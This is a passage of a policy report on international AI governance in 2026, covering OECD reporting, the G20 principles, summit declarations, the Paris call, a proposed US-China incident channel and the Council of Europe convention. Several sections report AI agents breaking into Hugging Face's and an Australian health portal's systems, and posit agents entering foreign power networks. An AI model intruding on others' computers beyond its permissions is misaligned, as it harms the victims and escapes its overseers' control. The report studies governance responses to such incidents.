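Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The 20 organisations that had filed reports by September 2025 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, but no Chinese developer.

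The OECD's analysis of those 20 reports found that large technology companies described more advanced ways of evaluating risk than smaller organisations. Few organisations apart from the largest used technical tools, such as watermarks, to identify AI-generated content. A small developer can learn from these descriptions, but they are weak evidence of safety, because a company can describe a good procedure and then not follow it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face more than a year after the company filed its report. The break-in happened during tests that on-call staff had advised continuing despite an alert.

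The OECD updated the framework around the time the G7's digital ministers met in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version uses more sources of data, and there are also efforts to get companies to use the OECD's incident categories. If companies do so, readers could compare what a developer says about its safeguards with what later went wrong.

A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima Process. Tanner and colleagues do not give a reason. The leaders may have had other priorities, since their AI commitments were mostly about protecting children, and they also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Or they may have considered a voluntary questionnaire from 2025 too minor to discuss at their lunch with the heads of the companies that complete it. There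 is no public evidence for either explanation.

The framework continues despite the omission because the OECD runs it, but companies that have not filed are under less pressure to do so. The framework still has support from four G7 members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan), which have since signed a text in Paris that names the Hiroshima Process as a foundation for further work.

The OECD could make the questionnaire more useful for cross-border risks by also asking companies how many times in the past year their systems entered someone else's computers without permission, whom they told, and how quickly. Companies could refuse to answer, but the public would see which questions they left blank.

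### The G20's Carolina Principles

The G20 has more members than the G7 and includes the United States and China. In late summer 2026 its innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Domino Theory reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had urged countries to adopt them.

The principles discourage laws written specifically for AI. Governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector and pass new ones only for "novel considerations" that existing laws do not address. For example, a medical regulator would check an AI tool that reads X-rays much as it checks other medical devices. That is reasonable for many products, since the regulator already knows what a dangerous misdiagnosis looks like.

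Relying on existing law works less well when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer by itself, because neither computer crime laws nor product rules clearly cover that case. A government could therefore argue that such an agent is a "novel consideration" and pass a law on reporting such cases. A company that opposed the law could cite the same principles and argue that cybersecurity rules were enough.

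China's signature is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. China already has special rules for deepfakes and generative AI, and nothing suggests it plans to repeal them. The United States and China could both sign because the principles required neither to change its laws. The principles also give other governments no new way to learn about an incident in either country.

The G20's direction may change in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency from the United States. Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the group that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). It would normally need the agreement of the United States, which will still be a member, because the G20 usually works by consensus.

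### The AI summits, from Bletchley to Geneva

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, but China did not. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused on open, inclusive and sustainable AI. China was among the 58 countries that signed its statement, while the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain objected that the statement did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The signatories only took note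 of the voluntary commitments from the first two summits, according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 emphasized sharing AI's benefits, and 86 countries signed, including the United States and China, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. This was the largest group of signatories so far, but the text was one of the least demanding. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the result "generic voluntary promises", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all. Geneva is due to host the next summit in 2027.

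### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Some governments responded to the events of summer 2026 by writing a more demanding text without waiting for the superpowers. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Neither the United States nor China signed.

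The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop open safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and help countries in every region get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
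- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards or consultations should begin. For example, governments could agree to meet when a model can break into a well-defended power company without human help. The leaders did not propose a threshold or say who would measure whether a model had reached it. The developer would probably be the first to know, so the plan also needs a rule about whom the developer must tell.

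The first request has a similar gap. The leaders addressed it to the companies themselves, but a test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. The EU can make testing mandatory in its own market, but Moldova, which also signed, has much less power over a developer in San Francisco.

Finnish President Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Norwegian Prime Minister Støre said frontier AI development must go at a speed that lets people keep control. Neither proposed a speed limit or a pause.

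### The Paris call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting text, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an early version with six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the earlier list.

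| Which text? | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates (and the European Commission) |
| Paris call only | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public collection of test methods and results. A country with no testing institute, such as Sierra Leone, could use the collection to check what others had found about a model before buying it. However, the text has no deadline and does not specify who will fund or run the collection.

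Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control. The shutdown promise includes models in training and internal use, so it covers unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face attack. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker. It applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and has to be consistent with existing practices, so a company could claim that it already does enough.

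Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Such a law would not have helped Australia much in 2026, because the damage to its health portal was small. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could have warned them about the agents' unauthorised internet access weeks before the July attack.

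On incident reporting, the signatories called rapid alerts essential but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Singapore's proposed pilot is more specific. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word. None of the versions is binding, so the difference has no legal effect, but officials who want to set up inspections will need to know which version their government supports.

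*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits, meaning no level of danger at which every signatory would have to stop. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

### What has happened since?

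The September call led to the online meeting in October at which Singapore proposed its reporting pilot. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed a non-binding statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their AI bodies plan to share testing methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do, and their cybersecurity agencies will take part. The statement is a small step, but unlike the two larger texts, it names the offices that will do the work.

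Norway could also keep the subject on the agenda in 2027. It will chair Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation that year and plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). At home, its government is working on an AI safety strategy, Urke reported in October in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026).

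The coalitions that the superpowers lead have different aims. The State Department expects to fund three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. The first is a pilot to track shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. Neither the pilot nor the accord would warn a hospital about a dangerous AI agent, but Pax Silica shows how fast a coalition can move from a declaration to a funded pilot when a rich member wants it to.

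Several participants in the July dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, because it has no public roadmap. They were equally sceptical of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, noting that it had no Western members and few African ones, and said it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

### Do countries without leading developers have leverage?

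Supporters of coalitions argue that countries can influence frontier AI without building it, by offering developers government contracts, customers, technical standards, sites for data centres and expert staff. Some of these give countries much more influence than others.

**Market access** is probably the strongest source of leverage these countries have, and they can increase it by acting together. Suppose a country requires developers to keep secure logs of what their agents do, and complying costs a developer $200 million a year. If the developer makes only $50 million in annual profit there, it will leave. If ten such countries adopt the same rule, and one logging system satisfies them all, the developer will spend $200 million to keep $500 million. But if each country writes its own rule, and each rule costs another $200 million, the developer will leave all ten. Because the leverage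 depends on identical rules, a declaration that lets each government interpret "rigorous standards" differently adds little.

There is good evidence that rules in a large market can change a product elsewhere. When the EU required new phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. But companies can instead withhold products. In 2024 Meta kept a new AI model out of the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. A government that depends on a model may then give in before the company does. Tanner and colleagues report that, since Washington held up Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will still have access to American frontier models.

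**Procurement** conditions need no new law. A health ministry could refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't promise to report intrusions by its agents within 24 hours, including intrusions by models the ministry doesn't use. Canada, Germany and Kenya could put the same clause in their contracts next year. The United States already uses contracts as leverage. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Smaller buyers have less power, particularly if they have no other supplier. Nordic and Baltic ministers have acknowledged that they rely too heavily on a few companies for critical digital services.

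Small countries have a formal say in **technical standards**. The main international committee on AI standards is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each participating country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's. At the main voting stage, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The committee developed ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can check whether a company assigns responsibility and assesses risks as the standard requires, but the standard does not measure whether a particular model can attack a water plant.

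Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards that support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. A company can use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. Companies, including foreign ones, therefore have a strong reason to follow the standards even though they are voluntary. The standards now being written mostly support the rules for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed, so they will not do much about frontier models soon.

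Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence, because a large company can pay ten engineers to attend drafting meetings while a small country may send nobody. The committees could also matter less if the United States and China write competing standards. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the dialogue thought the two countries might split over standards for agents. At a UN technology summit in July, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models.

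Countries that host **computing sites** have some leverage over AI companies, which need land and electricity. In 2025 OpenAI announced large data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries later signed the September call. A host country can require a company to keep records or accept inspections as a condition of a building permit. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at the machines whether a customer is training a dangerous model. The company may also build elsewhere if the conditions are too strict, and a host such as the United Arab Emirates needs American permission to import the most advanced chips.

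Countries can **pool expertise** for less than the cost of a data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release partly because its staff can find problems that developers want to fix. Norway shares some of the benefit through the November agreement, and other countries could make similar arrangements. Bengio and researchers from several European institutions have proposed that countries go further and combine their computing power, data and talent to develop advanced AI themselves. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which supports the idea, argues that countries need to cooperate because so few companies control AI. Such a project would give its members direct knowledge of frontier models, but it would be expensive and would add another developer to the race.

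### How much does the absence of the United States and China matter?

It matters differently for each of the September call's demands:

| Demand | What the signatories could do without Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|
| Share reports of serious incidents | Share what their own regulators and victims know, and ask companies to report voluntarily |
| Require tests before release | Require them for models on sale in their countries, but probably not for models used only inside American or Chinese laboratories |
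| Give every region access to expertise | Most of it, if richer members pay |
| Verify frontier development | Very little, because almost all of the computing power is elsewhere |
| Meet when a model crosses a threshold | Meet, but only if a developer or its government tells them |

The US government did not sign the Paris call, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, which partly makes up for its absence. OpenAI, for example, can warn Finland about an intrusion without the US government signing anything. However, the companies could withdraw their promises, and the US government can limit what they share by classifying it or imposing export controls. No Chinese company signed the call, so it offers no similar way to get information from China.

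Waiting for both superpowers would also have drawbacks. Both signed on at the New Delhi summit, which produced only voluntary initiatives. Participants in the July dialogue agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances, but the 20 countries behind the September call can agree without it on a shared reporting form, a shared contract clause and a list of contacts who can be reached at night. Several of them, including Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, also belong to Pax Silica, so they could raise the same proposals with American officials there.

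## What can the United States and China agree on?

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents. But as of 5 December 2026, neither government had publicly said what counts as serious, who would send a warning or what the other side should do after receiving one.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American team, and the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought political officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. But Asia Society says that generalists ran the talks for both countries.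 The channel lapsed after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that each country already wanted this for its own reasons, so their diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement therefore changed little, but neither side could accuse the other of failing to give something in return.

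Talks resumed because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. Lizzi Lee, one of the experts in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says Chinese officials first suspected hype but later worried that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

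Bessent made a more specific proposal on 20 September, at trade talks in Manhattan with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. China's first public account of the talks did not mention the idea. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and within two days both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

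### Do the two announcements match?

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's text of 25 September and the Chinese State Council's text of 26 September. They are nearly identical:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
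| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). China's text still called it AI. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems, but an official could argue that a failure in a simple chatbot is an AI incident and not an SI incident. A one-sentence definition would prevent that argument.

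The word "next" suggests an earlier exchange. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports that the two countries held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their economic consultations. Neither text specifies who should attend the next one.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is unclear how this would work alongside the AI channel. If an American military AI agent damaged a Chinese port's computers, the Pentagon might use only the military channel, or the offices running the two channels might each assume that the other had made the call.

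### What happened in November?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September deal had not listed pre-release testing or keeping people in command.

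Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump later said they had agreed that some limits on AI would be good, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

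There appears to be no public report of a separate dialogue session in November. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) predicted in September that the White House text referred to the Shenzhen meeting. Either way, neither government published rules for the channel in November.

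The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle there, and it is unclear whether they will make time for AI.

### Did they agree to keep humans in military decisions?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

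This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the agreement so far is one American official's description of it. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control, and the two governments do not seem to have published a joint text.

The description also allows very different practices. Suppose a naval defence system identifies a target, chooses a weapon and gives an officer eight seconds to cancel the launch. One government could say a human was involved, while the other could say the machine had decided. Bessent's two phrases also differ, because "any" decision would include a small drone attack and "major" actions might not. Even with better wording, neither country could easily check the other's weapons, because an outside observer cannot see whether an officer or a program approved a strike.

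The understanding could still be useful. Each president has a good reason not to let software start a war, so neither needs a concession from the other. A public statement in both languages would give officers in each country something to cite when a contractor offers to remove the human from a system.

### What is settled, and what is not?

| Question | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Yes, both governments have announced it |
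| Is it working? | Neither government has announced that it is |
| What triggers a warning? | Not public; Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents |
| Who staffs it? | Not public |
| How fast must each side warn and reply? | Not public |
| What must a warning contain? | Not public |
| What follows a warning? | Not public |
| Does it cover military AI? | Not public |

Secrecy may explain some of these gaps. Officials may have agreed on more than they have announced, and governments have good reason not to publish the number of a crisis line. They have less reason to hide what triggers a warning, because AI companies need to know which events to report to their own government.

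In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Either country could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Older crisis lines had the same problems, and some overcame them.

### What made the US-Soviet lines work?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next summer the two governments opened a direct link. It carried text rather than voice, because people can translate a written message carefully and reread it. Operators sent test messages every hour.

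The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident could also require one government to explain something that the other can already see and may misunderstand.

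In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that could set off a nuclear weapon. A duty officer could apply that rule without first establishing the cause. In 1988 the two countries opened risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres mostly sent routine notices, such as notices of missile tests, so their staff had plenty of practice before any emergency.

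A warning can fail even after a government receives it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. The rocket looked to them like an American missile, and officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin before it fell into the sea.

### Why did calls to China go unanswered?

The US-China lines have a worse record. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called it a mistake caused by bad maps, but many people in China believed it was deliberate. The two governments had set up a direct line between their presidents the year before, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

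In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. American diplomats tried for hours to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own hotline. But Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that when Americans used the crisis line, it rang in "an empty room". In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

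These failures stem from Chinese procedure and policy rather than poor equipment. Chinese officers usually need approval from senior leaders before they speak to a foreign government in a crisis, and those leaders may want time to agree on a position. Some Chinese strategists also argue that crisis lines help the United States operate close to China's coast with less risk. Beijing has also cut off contact in protest. It halted several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Xi met Biden in November 2023.

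An AI channel may do better because China would often be the country that needs the warning. If an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese power network, for example, leaving the call unanswered would mostly hurt China.

### What would a working AI channel need?

Imagine that a company in San Francisco discovers that one of its agents has entered the computers of a power company in Guangdong. It is 3 a.m. in Beijing. The channel would work if the following happened:

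1. The company tells one American office immediately.
2. A duty officer checks the event against a short list. Unauthorised access to foreign critical infrastructure is on it, so nobody has to wake a minister.
3. The officer sends a written form with the time, the internet addresses that the agent used, the systems it entered and whether the company has stopped it.
4. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt within, say, 30 minutes. The officer needs no approval for this, because confirming receipt does not mean accepting the American explanation.
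5. The Chinese office alerts the power company and whichever agency might otherwise treat the intrusion as an attack.
6. Both sides send an update within a day and agree when to close the case.

The fourth step addresses the main problem with earlier calls to China. A government can prepare a neutral reply in advance, such as "we have received your message and are checking it", and let a junior officer send it. The fifth step addresses the Norwegian problem.

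Both governments would also have to choose one office from the many that deal with AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building a formal crisis mechanism later. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that most experts on frontier AI work outside government, so the duty officer would need a list of engineers to call as well as diplomats.

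Monthly tests of the channel would take few resources and would show whether anyone answers. The two governments could also use it to report small incidents, such as a criminal group using a particular open model, so that their staff know one another before a crisis.

### The case for a narrow technical exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest, with technical experts from both governments meeting regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining or a treaty. The talks would cover only hacking, errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They would leave out chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing open models.

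MacCarthy and Schonander mainly argue that an exchange without concessions is hard to break. If China improves a test for biological misuse because the test is useful to China, it has no reason to drop the test during a dispute with Washington. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its weakness is that a country can share its methods and still release a dangerous model. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom they quote, wants the talks to lead to some limits on AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander think such limits would have to wait until the two sides trust each other more.

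Xiao's wider agenda includes a list of infrastructure that neither country's AI should attack, voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyber operations, and a joint working group on testing and incident reporting. Xiao considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising place to start, and thinks child protection and jobs may be the least sensitive subjects. The scientists could meet online or in third countries, where they would worry less about visas or trouble at home. These proposals would require more trust than a technical seminar, because a list of protected power stations would also identify valuable targets.

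*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The history of crisis lines supports this. The US-Soviet centres handled ordinary business every week, while the US-China lines went mostly unused until something went wrong.

The exchange and the channel also depend on each other. Two governments that have never compared severity scales may read the same warning differently. But they should not spend years on seminars before naming a duty officer, because the incidents have already begun. Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face in July.

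### Could the channel do harm?

False alarms are likely because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suspicious events are serious. If officials correctly flag 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will send about 9 useful warnings and 50 false ones. Only about 15% of the warnings would be real, and a duty officer in Beijing might soon stop taking them seriously. Two levels of warning would help, with a routine notice for anything odd and an urgent alert for events on the agreed list.

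**False excuses** are more dangerous. If an American or Chinese spy agency were caught inside the other country's network, it could blame an escaped AI agent, and the channel would make that excuse look respectable. The receiving government should therefore check any warning by asking for records and comparing them with what it finds in its own network. A warning is also more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything.

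Both governments will worry that warnings could help the other side with **intelligence gathering**. A warning reveals that an intrusion worked, and a detailed one could also reveal how a company monitors its agents or where a network is weak. The two governments already suspect each other. American officials accuse Chinese groups of hacking US infrastructure, and China's national vulnerability database has accused Anthropic's Claude of containing a backdoor (a hidden way in). The form described above limits the risk by including only what the victim needs, but some risk remains, and each government will probably keep some incidents to itself.

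The last worry is that one side will use the talks as leverage. The September deal came out of trade negotiations, and Bessent leads on both subjects. His role gives the talks an American sponsor close to the president, but the link to trade makes it easy for either country to cancel an AI meeting over tariffs. US officials said in September that chip controls were not part of the AI talks. China has repeatedly asked to reopen discussion of the controls, so it may not accept that separation forever.

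The arrangement was tested on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before talks. Xi nevertheless met Trump and called for more cooperation on AI safety. That is mildly encouraging, though making a general remark is easier than sending experts to a meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remains open.

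A short written promise to keep the channel open during any dispute would be a sensible protection. China has broken off contact before, so the promise might fail, but it would at least let duty officers keep answering until a leader orders them to stop.

### Does the channel help anyone else?

Other countries would benefit if the channel prevented a conflict between the two largest military spenders. They would also benefit indirectly if a warning made an American or Chinese developer stop an agent that was entering computers in several countries.

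But neither text requires the two governments to warn anyone else. If an American AI agent entered the systems of power companies in Guangdong and Vietnam, the US government could tell China that night without telling Vietnam. Vietnam might be worse off than with no agreement if American officials felt that warning China was enough. A regular exchange of test methods could also widen the knowledge gap between the two countries and everyone else.

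The Cold War gives some hope that agreements between two countries can spread. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971, France and Britain signed similar ones with Moscow in 1976 and 1977. The 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents later opened a similar arrangement to all states.

MacCarthy and Schonander expect the US-China talks could eventually grow into a wider network of specialists, provided it has no regulatory power. Washington and Beijing could take three smaller steps sooner:

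- **Warn every victim.** Whenever either country sends an alert through the channel, the same duty officer would send the basic facts to any other country whose computers the agent had entered.
- **Use a common form.** If the channel recorded the same few facts as Singapore's proposed reporting pilot, officials could pass on a warning without rewriting it.
- **Publish a yearly count.** The two governments could say how many tests, notices and urgent alerts they had sent, without naming companies or victims.

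None of these steps would put either country under an international supervisor, which is what the Trump administration objects to most. China has asked for better cross-border cooperation in emergencies, so it would find it hard to publicly refuse the warnings to third countries. The yearly count would be the hardest to get, because it would show how often each country's AI had gone wrong. Even if the two countries published only the number of test messages that received a reply, other governments could see whether anyone was monitoring the messages.

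## Is a binding treaty or a new international agency within reach?

The deal between Washington and Beijing is a political promise that either government can drop. A treaty would create legal duties, and an agency could check whether governments and companies carry them out. One binding treaty on AI exists, but it is not yet in force and has no inspectors.

### What does the Council of Europe convention require?

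The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The text from the Council of Europe (2024) requires each country that joins to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- assess and reduce AI's risks to them, with tests before first use where appropriate
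- let people complain to an authority, and give them enough information to contest a decision that relied on AI
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights
- report on its progress to the other members within two years, and periodically after that

If a Norwegian benefits office used AI to refuse a disabled man's claim, for example, he would have a right to know enough about the system to challenge the refusal.

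The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might still cover OpenAI's July test because the agents took private data, but a government would have to argue that it does.

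Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must address risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. A government that chose the second could do fairly little about a frontier developer and still say it had complied.

The convention requires its members to exchange information about AI's significant effects, including risks that arise in research or in private companies, but only "as appropriate". It sets no deadline and names no contacts. Australia has not signed the convention, and membership would not have given it an earlier warning about its health portal.

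The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories in late October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are. If the fifth came on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

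The United States signed under President Biden. Ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate and a president who wanted it.

### What stronger agreements have people proposed?

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical ways of checking compliance. Most current proposals are much clearer about the rules than about enforcement or checking.

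The Finnish-Norwegian call asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, a developer might have to tell its government within days if its model reached the threshold in an agreed test. The government would then tell the institution, and member states would meet to agree on safeguards before the model's release.

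In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter design, the International AI Organisation. It would check whether each country regulates its developers properly and leave national regulators to inspect companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares it to the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but countries fear its public lists because foreign banks become wary of doing business with listed countries.

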